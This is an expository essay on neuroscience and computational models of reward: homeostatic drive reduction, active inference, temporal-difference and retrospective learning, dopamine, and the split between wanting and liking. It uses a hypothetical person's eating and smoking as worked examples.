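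In the simulation, an agent perceives the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. Alcohol follows an hour later in either case. Warming reduces the total departure from the setpoint over the next day, so it earns more reward, and the agent learns to choose it. If no alcohol follows the cue after this learning, the agent overheats, as the rats did.

In this simulation, Keramati and Gutkin supplied a warming response of suitable size and timing, so the agent only had to learn when to use it. The result shows that anticipation is compatible with drive reduction if the agent can learn to connect a cue with its later consequences. Hull's version lacked this kind of learning, which also lets money and other signals of reward acquire value. A harder test would be an action that no reflex could produce, such as pressing a lever for warmth. The model predicts that animals can learn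 to do this when a signal precedes cold, whereas under the rival theory of predictive homeostasis, as Keramati and Gutkin read it, only reflexes can occur in anticipation.

### Taste as an estimate of need

Food takes a long time to reach the blood, but dopamine neurons respond to it at once. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward from an estimate, $\hat{K}$, of how much the food will change the body's internal state. The brain bases this estimate on taste, smell and texture, while the body changes by the true amount, $K$. Saccharin rewards a hungry rat because its taste predicts calories it doesn't contain. Food infused into a vein has no taste, so its estimated benefit is zero.

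An experiment on thirst separates the two quantities. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Animals that got water by mouth switched to the yellow key and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. Those that got it through the tube never switched, although the water would have quenched their thirst just as well. When animals received water by both routes, when they stopped depended only on the total amount.

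But taste can't be the only source of the estimate. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better after absorption. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* describes stretch sensors in the gut that signal how much energy will soon be available. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, from January 2026, describes gut signals as playing a large part in controlling dopamine. $\hat{K}$ is probably better treated as a running estimate that starts with taste and improves as food moves through the gut.

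Overeating needs one more term. For very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ that doesn't depend on need:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t) + T$$

In the simplest case, there is one need, and drive is the squared distance from its setpoint. A bonus of $T$ for a portion of $K$ units then has the same effect as raising the setpoint by $T/2K$. If each portion contains 4 units and the bonus is 8, Maya eats as if her setpoint were 1 unit higher, or equivalently as if she were 1 unit hungrier. Simulated agents with access to such food settled above their true setpoint.

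The bonus makes the agent overeat. A mistaken estimate alone would not, because if food tastes twice as nourishing as it is, the agent expects to overshoot sooner and should stop eating earlier. So the model can explain overeating only if part of food's reward has nothing to do with need, which is close to what Hull's critics had argued.

### Active inference

The main rival theory doesn't use reward. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, start from the fact that an animal can survive in only a narrow range of states. A fish is nearly always in water, so being on land is improbable for it. They define the surprise of a state as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability for that kind of animal (the animal needn't feel surprised), and argue that animals stay alive by acting to keep surprise low. Since an animal can't calculate surprise directly,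 it minimises an upper limit on it, called free energy.

Setpoints then become predictions. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) sets out one version, in which Maya's brain predicts normal blood sugar and an expected shortfall is a prediction error that she can remove by eating. A burger raises her blood sugar only much later, so her brain relies on a learned model that connects the burger in her mouth with the later rise in blood sugar. The model also lets her eat before her blood sugar has dropped.

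People new to the theory often object that an animal that avoided surprise would find a dark room and stay there. Friston and colleagues reply that animals do this when they go to bed, but they can't stay there because they would soon become dehydrated or short of sugar, which are surprising states. The reply is sound, but it works only because the theory has already classed dehydration as improbable, so its probabilities carry the same information as a list of setpoints.

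Keramati and Gutkin make this connection exact by supposing that the probability of a bodily state falls off with its drive:

$$p(H) \propto e^{-D(H)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad -\ln p(H) = D(H) + \text{constant}$$

Surprise and drive then differ only by a constant, and the reward for an outcome is the logarithm of how much more probable the new state is than the old one. Maya's dinner has a reward of 7.8, so it moves her to a state about 2,400 times as probable for a creature like her.

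Supporters of active inference see a deeper advantage in dropping reward. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* argues that explanations by reward are circular, because psychologists define a reward as whatever strengthens behaviour and then use it to explain why behaviour grew stronger. This is a good objection to an unspecified reward function, but it has much less force against Keramati and Gutkin, whose reward depends on quantities such as temperature that an experimenter can measure separately. Active inference also needs a source for its preferences. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* points out that free energy is only mathematics and has to get its biological content from homeostasis. A builder who chose active inference for Maya would still have to decide which states her body expects.

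### What would tell the two accounts apart

Success at ordinary tasks won't do it, since *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that agents of the two kinds often perform about equally well on standard benchmarks. The better tests come from the rule by which an active inference agent chooses. It picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which has two parts:

$$G = \underbrace{D_{KL}[\,Q \,\|\, C\,]}_{\text{risk}} + \text{ambiguity}$$

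Risk measures how far the distribution of states that the agent predicts, $Q$, differs from the distribution it prefers, $C$. Ambiguity measures how little the agent's observations would reveal about its state.

The risk term makes the agent match a preferred distribution over states, whereas a reward maximiser seeks the single best state. If two bodily states differ in drive by 1, the formula above gives Maya a preferred distribution that puts her in the better state 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. Given a choice between an option that always leads to the better state and one that leads to it 73% of the time, a reward maximiser takes the first, but an active inference agent that follows the formula takes the second because its outcomes match $C$ exactly.

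That experiment would not be decisive on its own, because an active inference agent can also maximise reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) writes the preferences as $C \propto e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is reward and $\beta$ sets how sharply the agent prefers the best states. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the agent maximises reward and keeps its options open only when several plans tie. The standard version is guaranteed to do this only when planning one step ahead, and longer plans need a newer, recursive version. Because the prediction depends on $\beta$, an experimenter would have to estimate $\beta$ from some of a person's choices and test the prediction on others.

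The ambiguity term predicts that people will give up some reward for information. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, worked out when this helps. If rewards stay fixed, the losses of standard active inference keep growing in proportion to the number of attempts. Rescaling the information term fixes this but gives no advantage over a good reward learner. The rescaled version does better than one leading kind of reward learner when goals shift in response to the agent's own experience, as they would in a body whose setpoints adapt. So active inference is most useful where the 2014 model is least realistic. Information seeking isn't decisive evidence for active inference, though, because a builder can also give a reward learner an innate reward for curiosity.

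### Newer versions of the model

In the 2014 model, the body stayed the same whenever the agent did nothing, so an agent that had reached its setpoints could stop acting permanently. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) let the body change by itself in continuous time. Their simulated agent must find two hidden resources and keep returning to them, which it learns to do.

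When bodily variables affect one another, the best path may first lead away from a setpoint. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which the body tolerates a higher temperature because it helps to end an infection. They also report that researchers have run versions of the model in a real robot and in simulated bodies that learn to move so they can feed themselves. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes using estimates of internal state as the primary reward for artificial agents in general, but does not test this design.

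*Reward Bases*, from 2024, changes the agent so that it keeps a separate learned value for each kind of reward and weights each by the current need. Its choices can then change as soon as its bodily needs do. This would suit Maya, who shouldn't have to relearn the value of dinner each time she gets hungry. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* uses the original equation, with taste as the estimate of intake, to model how appetite changes in depressed people.

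### Motives without a setpoint

Keramati and Gutkin state that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, and they name social rewards and novelty as the main gaps. They also mention parents sacrificing themselves for their children, behavior that a drive to keep one's own body stable could not produce.

One response is to add variables. Yoshida and colleagues interpret the evidence on isolation and the mouse hypothalamus this way, which gives some support to the idea of a setpoint for company. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) include another agent's bodily state in an agent's own observations or drive, so that helping can bring relief to the helper. That would give Maya a reason to phone her friend. Other researchers have suggested that the financial goals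 people set themselves act as setpoints.

The model explains less the further we extend it beyond bodily needs. A thermometer can establish a setpoint for temperature, but we would have to infer a setpoint for wealth from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Departures from a setpoint in either direction also raise drive equally, so somebody who had just reached a financial goal would find a windfall as unpleasant as a loss of the same size. And a person at every setpoint can gain no further reward, yet Maya, fed, rested and in good company, might still sit down at the piano to learn something difficult. Her resolution to stop smoking also corresponds to no bodily variable.

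The cigarette fits the model better. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that setpoints might adapt to experience, and a later version of the model built on this idea reproduces escalating cocaine use. If years of smoking have moved a setpoint in Maya's body, an evening without nicotine takes her away from it, and smoking brings real relief. That would explain why she smokes now, but not why she smoked her first cigarette, before the setpoint had moved.

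## Choosing a rule for learning value

Maya's dinner rewards her when she eats it, but she gets up earlier, when the oven timer rings. She also notices the packet on the table before she has smoked anything. Neither the timer nor the packet is rewarding in itself, so the model needs a rule for how such things gain value from the rewards that follow them. The usual choice is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn to predict.

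### Temporal-difference learning step by step

The learner keeps an estimate, $V$, of the reward still to come, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$. At each step it compares its last estimate with a newer one that includes whatever has just happened. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write the difference as

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

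where $r(t)$ is the reward that arrives, $V(t)$ is the old estimate and $V(t+1)$ is the estimate for the situation that comes next. This difference is the prediction error. The learner then moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the way towards the new one:

$$V(t) \leftarrow V(t) + \alpha\,\delta(t)$$

Suppose the timer always rings just before dinner, dinner is worth 7.8, the learning rate is 0.1, and the wait is too short for discounting to matter. On the first evening the timer has no value, so dinner produces an error of 7.8 and the timer's value rises to 0.78. On the second evening the error is 7.02 and the value rises to 1.48. After $n$ evenings the value is $7.8\,(1 - 0.9^{n})$, which gives 5.1 after ten evenings and 7.5 after thirty.

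The timer's ring also produces an error. If Maya was expecting nothing just before it, her estimate jumps to the timer's stored value, and that jump is a positive error even though she hasn't eaten yet.

| Evening | Error when the timer rings | Error when dinner is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 31 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| 31, if dinner has burnt | 7.5 | −7.5 |

The jump at the timer can itself drive learning about earlier events. If Maya always switches the oven on beforehand, the switch starts to gain value on the second evening, from the timer's 0.78. Value moves back along a chain of events this way, one link at a time, and the learner never has to remember the whole evening to work out which event to credit. Discounting limits how much value reaches the early links. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, an event ten steps before dinner would end up with a value of 2.7.

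### A stored value outlasts the need

The rule has a flaw when used to model bodily needs, because it changes a stored value only through experience and not when the need itself changes. According to the drive equation, a second identical meal is worth nothing to Maya once she has eaten. But if the timer rings again at nine o'clock, its stored value is still 7.5. Ten worthless second dinners would lower it to 2.6, which would be far too low the next evening, when she was hungry again.

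Animals don't seem to need this relearning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) cites a finding that when a particular food loses its appeal, the brain's response to it drops immediately. Schultz and colleagues had noted that a stimulus's value to an animal depends on the animal's internal state, but their equations have no term for hunger.

A builder could treat "timer while hungry" and "timer while full" as two situations, but then Maya would have to learn each value separately. The *Reward Bases* model avoids this by keeping a separate value for each need. Maya might also recalculate the timer's value from what she knows about dinner, but that is planning, which belongs with the theory of choice.

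### Dopamine as the prediction error

Temporal-difference learning became the standard account of how brains learn value because of dopamine, a chemical messenger released by a small group of cells in the midbrain. Schultz and colleagues reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate at exactly the moment when the juice was due. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons behaved this way. Maya's table shows the same pattern, including the drop, which corresponds to the burnt dinner.

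A matching pattern doesn't show that dopamine causes learning, but experiments on an effect called blocking give better evidence that it does. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no surprise. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, a 2013 experiment found that rats did learn about the added cue when researchers artificially activated their dopamine neurons. Other experimenters found that suppressing these neurons had the effect of a negative prediction error.

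*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter defending the standard account, describes a test of the subtraction in the formula. Mice moved towards a reward in virtual reality, and the experimenters sometimes teleported them closer to it or further away. Dopamine briefly rose after a jump forwards and fell after a jump backwards, so it followed the *change* in value, as $V(t+1) - V(t)$ requires.

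### Learning by looking backward

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals learn in the other direction. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay from the same laboratory, explains the idea with a person who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. The person searches memory for a likely cause, settles on the restaurant, and only then forms the prediction that eating there again would be a mistake. The model is called ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". It first learns how often a cue came before a reward, and then converts the result into a prediction by Bayes' rule:

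$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = p(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$$

Say Maya's timer rang forty times, once before each of her thirty dinners and ten times for the laundry. The first term looks back from dinner, and it is 1 because the timer rang before every dinner. Dinners were three-quarters as frequent as rings, so the prediction is 0.75. Dopamine has a different role in this theory, which is to mark an event as meaningful enough to look back from, and so it controls whether any learning takes place.

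The theory led to the odd prediction that if rewards come a tenth as often, each one has to change the backward association ten times as much. This is because the association changes only when a reward arrives, while the estimates of how common rewards and cues are change all the time, and both have to cover the same stretch of the past. Otherwise, the conversion would mix old information with new.

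Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this on thirsty mice that heard a quarter-second tone shortly before getting a drop of sugar water. They counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick after hearing the tone, before the water came.

| Gap between trials | Pairings needed | Pairings × gap |
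|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The number of pairings did not affect how long learning took at gaps of up to ten minutes. The proportional rule failed at a gap of an hour, where it predicted 1.3 pairings. Dopamine followed the same pattern as licking. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings at the 60-second gap and after 3.6 at the 600-second gap.

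Burke and colleagues also kept the tones 60 seconds apart but left out half of the rewards. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number, so they needed about as many tones as mice rewarded every time. Novelty and sleep don't explain the effect, because mice that got only six pairings a day, 60 seconds apart, learned no faster per pairing than those that got fifty.

When the researchers fitted competing models to the licking data, a standard temporal-difference model scored 445.5 on a measure where lower is better, and ANCCR scored 347.2. Scaling the temporal-difference model's learning rate by the gap between rewards brought its score to 352.7, but the scaled model failed to reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. The researchers also call the scaling ad hoc because it doesn't follow from the theory. That is a fair complaint if we want an explanation, but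 a builder who wants to predict behaviour could use the scaled model, since it fits the licking data almost as well as ANCCR.

It is less clear whether dopamine itself sets the learning rate. In *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) found that rats learned faster or slower depending on how uncertain they were. But dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a reward area deep in the brain, did not differ with the learning rate.

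Under the proportional rule, Maya's learning rate would double to 0.2 if she ate dinner only every second evening, always after the timer. After thirty evenings and only fifteen dinners, the timer's value would be 7.5, the same as if she had eaten dinner every evening. But the rule fails in mice when rewards are an hour apart, so it may not hold for dinners, which are at least a day apart.

### Free water and forgotten tones

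A year before Burke's results, a group at Harvard published an experiment that seemed to rule out the backward model. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice with an odour, A, that was followed by water 75% of the time. They then gave some mice extra water without warning, and others the same extra water but always after a new odour, C. In both groups A now preceded only half of all the water, so under the backward model the response to A should have weakened equally. Mice that got unannounced water did lick less after A, but those that got it after C licked as much as before, and their dopamine response to A fell only a little.

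Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the wait between trials has a value. Free water raises that value, so the arrival of odour A is a smaller improvement. In Maya's example, the timer produces an error of 7.5 if she was expecting nothing, but only 4.5 if snacks turn up so often that an ordinary moment in her kitchen is already worth 3.

This explanation depends on how the modeller divides time into situations. A version that gave the wait no value predicted no change in either group, and one that timed the wait perfectly predicted a decline in both. Critics of the theory dislike this freedom most. The Transmitter essay from Jeong's laboratory argues that temporal-difference learning is a family of models, and that modellers can nearly always rescue it by redefining the situations. Qian and colleagues have a partial answer. Neural networks trained by the temporal-difference method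 learned to divide time into situations like those in the team's best hand-built model, without anyone specifying them.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the mice may have treated odours A and C as the same kind of thing. Water after C would then still count as water after an odour, which would protect the link between A and water. This is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact fix of the kind the same laboratory objects to in its rivals.

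Their new experiments are harder to dismiss. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. The researchers then played tone A without any reward until the mice stopped licking when they heard it. Some mice heard only A during this period, while others also kept getting sugar water after B. When A was rewarded again, the first group responded within a few trials, so they had evidently kept the memory. In the second group, 40% never relearned, and the rest took as long as they had the first time. A third group started getting rewarded B trials only after the sessions with A alone had ended, and these mice also lost the memory of A.

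The backward model predicts this, because the link between A and the reward can weaken only when a reward arrives without A. The leading alternative holds that animals attribute the unrewarded trials to a separate hidden context, and it predicts that the memory would already have been protected when the B trials began.

If Maya stops smoking for a month but leaves the packet on the table, the simple temporal-difference model predicts that thirty sightings without a cigarette will reduce the packet's value to 4% of what it was. In the backward model, the link stays intact because every cigarette she has smoked still came from a packet, so a single lapse could make the packet as tempting as before. To weaken the link, she would need nicotine without the packet. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, mentions that nicotine patches might work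 partly in this way. This is only a suggestion, and a patch supplies nicotine steadily, whereas the mice received separate rewards.

Jeong and colleagues did find the same effect in mice with alcohol. In their preliminary human data, people who received cocaine in a treatment setting, away from their usual surroundings, reported less use over the following year. They call for controlled trials and warn that the cues of the treatment setting could become new triggers.

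### A circuit that subtracts

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, October 2025) reports the Harvard laboratory's search for the cells that do the subtraction. The researchers gave mice an odour followed, in place of a reward, by a pulse of light that made dopamine fibres release dopamine in one part of the striatum. During training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and dip when the light did not come. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water.

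They then activated only one type of striatal cell, the D1 neuron, in untrained mice, using seven patterns that included steady pulses and rising and falling ramps. Dopamine neurons responded as if adding the latest input from the D1 cells and subtracting the input from a moment earlier. If D1 activity stands for value, this is the formula for the prediction error, and the wiring for it exists before the animal has learned the task. The circuit also seems to matter for ordinary rewards. When the researchers silenced that part of the striatum in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour, the dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the expected water grew.

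The evidence that the brain can compute a temporal-difference error is about as direct as could be expected, but how far the circuit governs behaviour is still an open question. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) includes comments from researchers outside the group. Kauê Costa pointed out that the mice showed what they had learned in facial movements, and that a change in their choices would be more convincing. Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed ANCCR, said that the finding doesn't "totally rule out" his model, which also involves comparing the present with the recent past.

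The same recordings gave an estimate of the discount factor, 0.53 per second. At that rate, a dinner ten seconds away would count for less than 0.2% of its value. Campbell and colleagues note that another group estimated about 0.9, but at that rate a one-minute delay would reduce the dinner's value just as much. Neither rate could explain why anyone practises the piano for a benefit that is months away, so a builder shouldn't estimate a person's patience from these neurons.

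A more realistic kind of discounting might arise if different neurons have different discount factors, because their combined output gives special weight to the present. Suppose that half of Maya's valuation uses a factor of 0.2 per hour and half uses 0.95, that a cigarette at nine in the evening is worth 3, and that having resisted it is worth 4 an hour later. At eleven that morning, smoking is worth 0.90 to her and resisting 1.14, so she resolves not to smoke. At nine, smoking is worth 3 and resisting 2.3, so she smokes. With any single discount factor, her preference could never reverse just because time passed.

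### Dopamine ramps

The basic theory also does not easily explain a 2013 finding that dopamine can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Under the theory, such a ramp should disappear over repeated trials, because a large error late in the approach raises the value of the steps before it, which makes the error smaller the next time.

One way to save the prediction error is to give the brain two estimates of value. The first is the stored value, $V_S$, which changes slowly. The second, $V_M$, comes from a mental map of where the reward is, and can change after a single visit. The error becomes

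$$\delta = r + \gamma\,[\,k\,V_M(s') + (1-k)\,V_S(s')\,] - V_S(s)$$

where $s$ is the present location, $s'$ is the next one and $k$ sets how much weight the map gets. The map helps to set the target but not the prediction, because the stored value is what needs correcting. Imagine that Maya has eaten once at a new restaurant and returns by a different route. Her stored values for these streets are 0, while her map gives the next three corners values of 4, 5 and 6. With $k = 0.5$ and negligible discounting, the errors are 2, 2.5 and 3, which is a ramp. It fades over many trips as the stored values catch up, and ramps did fade in mice that ran the same track for many sessions. In simulations, a learner built this way also acquires accurate stored values sooner than one without a map.

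If this is right, Maya's knowledge of a place can begin to change her stored values before she eats there again. But the explanation is incomplete. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports an experiment in which mice ran along a virtual hallway for sugar water. Dopamine ramps appeared only when the pause between runs was short, although the mice ran equally fast before the reward whether the pause was short or long. The two-estimate model has no term for the length of the pause.

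### Signals that carry more than value

A prediction error in value is a single number, so it can't distinguish between equally good outcomes. If Maya expects pasta and finds a curry she likes just as much, the error is 0. Yet dopamine neurons respond to such swaps, according to Dudhabhate and Costa. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) conclude that groups of these neurons carry information about what was unexpected. Dudhabhate and Costa also cite evidence that dopamine supports learning without reward, and that the activity of some dopamine neurons tracks movement. They think the field will either greatly improve the temporal-difference framework or abandon it.

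The brain may also learn more than the average value of a reward. A phone call that always brings Maya a reward of 4 has the same expected reward as one that brings 8 or 0 with equal chance, but the second call's reward is uncertain. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the striatum represents the whole spread of possible rewards in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*. Representing this spread has greatly improved machine learning.

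Using behaviour to measure what an animal has learned poses a further difficulty. Most of these experiments treat licking as a sign of stored value, but temporal-difference learning doesn't specify what produces the licking. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) that the burst of dopamine helps to drive the response directly. If so, an animal's reaction to a cue partly reflects a momentary push, which is closer to wanting than to a stored estimate of value.

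### How much depends on the rule

A builder who picks the wrong rule will make the worst mistakes about values that are still changing. Suppose an observer measures the timer's value after ten evenings, finds 5.1, and uses it to estimate how rewarding dinner is. With the correct learning rate of 0.1, the answer is 7.8. Assuming a rate of 0.2 would give 5.7, which underestimates the reward by more than a quarter. After thirty evenings, the same mistake would give an estimate of 7.5, an error of about 4%. An observer can therefore interpret long-standing values in a stable life fairly safely, but needs a well-supported learning rate to interpret recent ones, such as the value of a new friendship or job.

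The rival models also converge on the same value if circumstances stay the same. If dinner follows the timer three times out of four, temporal-difference learning eventually gives the timer a value of three-quarters of 7.8, or about 5.9. The backward model gives the same value if it multiplies its prediction of 0.75 by the size of the reward.

The two rules make different predictions about values that no longer drive behaviour. If Maya hasn't reached for the packet in a month, the simple temporal-difference rule implies that it hardly tempts her any more, while the backward model implies that one cigarette would bring the temptation back. Recent evidence favours the backward model, at least in mice. A cautious builder could use temporal-difference learning for everyday prediction, with a separate value for each bodily need and a learning rate that can vary with the spacing of rewards. The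 model should also keep old associations after the behaviour has stopped.

Changing the rule would not change the list of innate rewards, because all these theories take the reward as given. In the temporal-difference formula, $r(t)$ is a number supplied from outside. The backward model applies only after a meaningful event, and doesn't explain what makes the first such event meaningful. When Campbell and colleagues replaced water with a pulse of light, the mice learned to expect the light. As the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa, it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place. If a builder leaves nicotine off Maya's list of innate rewards, neither rule will give the packet any value, however many cigarettes she smokes.

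## Separating wanting from liking

Suppose Maya has learned a value of 2 for the packet of cigarettes on her table. We can't predict from this value whether she will smoke tonight. On some evenings she barely notices the packet, and on others she can think of little else, even though she has learned nothing new about cigarettes in between.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain such swings by dividing reward into three components. Liking is the pleasure of getting something. Wanting, or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or its cue at a particular moment. Learning connects the cue with the reward. This sense of wanting excludes deliberate goals, which the everyday word includes, so Maya can want a cigarette while her goal is to stop smoking.

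Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine contributes to wanting but not to pleasure or reward learning. The blocking experiments suggest that their claim about learning was too strong, but their claim about pleasure has held up better.

### Measuring liking in animals

Newborn babies lick their lips and rhythmically stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something bitter. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) reports that apes, monkeys, rats and mice make corresponding movements. Researchers squirt a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, film its face, and count the movements in slow-motion playback. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the solution, so the count doesn't depend on how hard the rat would work for it.

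These movements change with hunger and learned aversions even when the taste stays the same. A fixed reflex to sweetness, unrelated to pleasure, would not explain this. The method's main limitation is that it works only for tastes, and there is no equivalent for measuring how much someone likes a phone call or a piano piece.

Experimenters can use this measure to test whether an intervention changes liking, wanting or both. Berridge and colleagues describe several such interventions in rodents, most of which act on the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in reward.

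| Intervention | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid drug in one cubic millimetre of the accumbens | Rises | Doubles or triples |
| Same drug almost anywhere else in the accumbens | Rises | Unchanged, or lower in one area |
| Suppressing dopamine | Falls | Unchanged |
| Amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, in the accumbens | Rises when a cue is present | Unchanged |
| A mutation that raises dopamine levels | Rises | Unchanged |

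The amphetamine result comes from rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar. When a cue for sugar appeared for 30 seconds, they pressed faster, and amphetamine made these bursts larger without affecting how much they pressed between cues. The table gives better evidence for wanting without liking than for liking without wanting, because the opioid injection that increased liking also made the animals eat more.

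An animal can also learn that a cue predicts a reward without wanting the cue itself. If a lever slides out of the wall just before food arrives, some rats approach the lever and nibble it, while others go straight to the food tray. The lever predicts food equally well for both groups, but only the first group will learn a new task just to make the lever appear. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, add that only the first group releases substantially more dopamine when they see the lever.

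### Evidence in people

The human evidence is weaker, because experimenters can't inject drugs into a cubic millimetre of a volunteer's brain. Berridge and colleagues mention crack cocaine users who scrabble after white granules they know are not cocaine, and patients with dopamine dysregulation, who take their drugs compulsively and may also gamble compulsively. These people are plainly drawn to things, but the descriptions include no separate measure of their pleasure. Brain scans show that cocaine, sex, food and money all activate an area that corresponds to one of the rat's liking hotspots, but scans can't establish that this activity causes the pleasure.

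People's own reports may not settle the matter either. In one experiment, happy faces shown too briefly to notice influenced how much people then consumed, although they reported no change in how they felt. Asking Maya how much she enjoys smoking would therefore give a builder useful but imperfect data. The separation of wanting from liking is well supported in rodents and plausible in people, where it would explain much about addiction.

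### The kappa equation

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, adjusted the stored value from temporal-difference learning by a factor $\kappa$ (kappa) for the present state of the body and brain. When a cue puts the animal in situation $s_t$, its pull is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the learned value of the immediate reward, and $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is the discounted value of whatever follows. The function $\tilde r$ has two forms:

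$$\tilde r(r_t,\kappa) = \kappa\, r_t \quad \text{(multiplicative)} \qquad\qquad \tilde r(r_t,\kappa) = r_t + \log \kappa \quad \text{(additive)}$$

Kappa is always positive. When the animal is in the same state as during learning, kappa equals 1 and the cue's pull is just its stored value. Hunger or a stimulant drug raises kappa above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own kappa, so hunger mainly strengthens the pull of food cues.

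Suppose Maya's cigarette has a learned value of 2, ignoring anything that follows it. When she is tense and sees the packet, her kappa is 3, so the momentary pull is 3 × 2 = 6. Her liking for the cigarette when she smokes it is only 1. Phoning her friend has a value of 3, so on a tense evening she chooses the cigarette. On a calm evening her kappa is 1 and the pull falls to 2, so she phones her friend instead.

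Maya's learned value is twice her liking. If she learned only from pleasure, years of smoking would have brought the learned value down to 1, the same as her liking. The example therefore relies on the innate reward from nicotine, so the reward in the learning rule can't simply be pleasure.

Kappa multiplies only the reward that comes next, and Zhang and colleagues used this to test the model. Their rats heard one sound, then a second sound, and then got sugar. If the sugar is worth $r$, the first sound has a pull of $\gamma r$ and the second has a pull of $\kappa r$. Raising kappa should therefore strengthen only the second sound's pull, even though the first sound gives the earliest warning of sugar.

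The researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the accumbens. These neurons normally responded most to the first sound. After amphetamine, or a month after a series of large doses, their responses shifted towards the second sound. The shift was present from the first trials, before the rats could relearn anything, and the response to the sugar did not change. The researchers acknowledge that this supports their model only if the second sound is the one the rats want most. The rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish much more often during that sound.

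The same feature would explain why Maya can make her resolution sincerely in the morning. The cigarette is still many steps away, so kappa doesn't multiply its reward, however tense she is. Economists call this extra weight on immediate rewards quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A mixture of discount factors can also reverse her preference as nine o'clock approaches, but it would do so every evening, whether or not she was tense or could see the packet.

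### The salt experiments

An experiment with salt gives striking evidence that bodily state affects wanting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with three metal levers, each sliding out of the wall with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and the third by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

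After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats overnight injections that mimic the body's signals of salt shortage, a state the animals had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more active.

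The rats did not taste the strong salt solution again until later that day. They then made 40 times as many liking movements as on any earlier day, and less than half as many disgust movements. Five days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever partly repelled them again.

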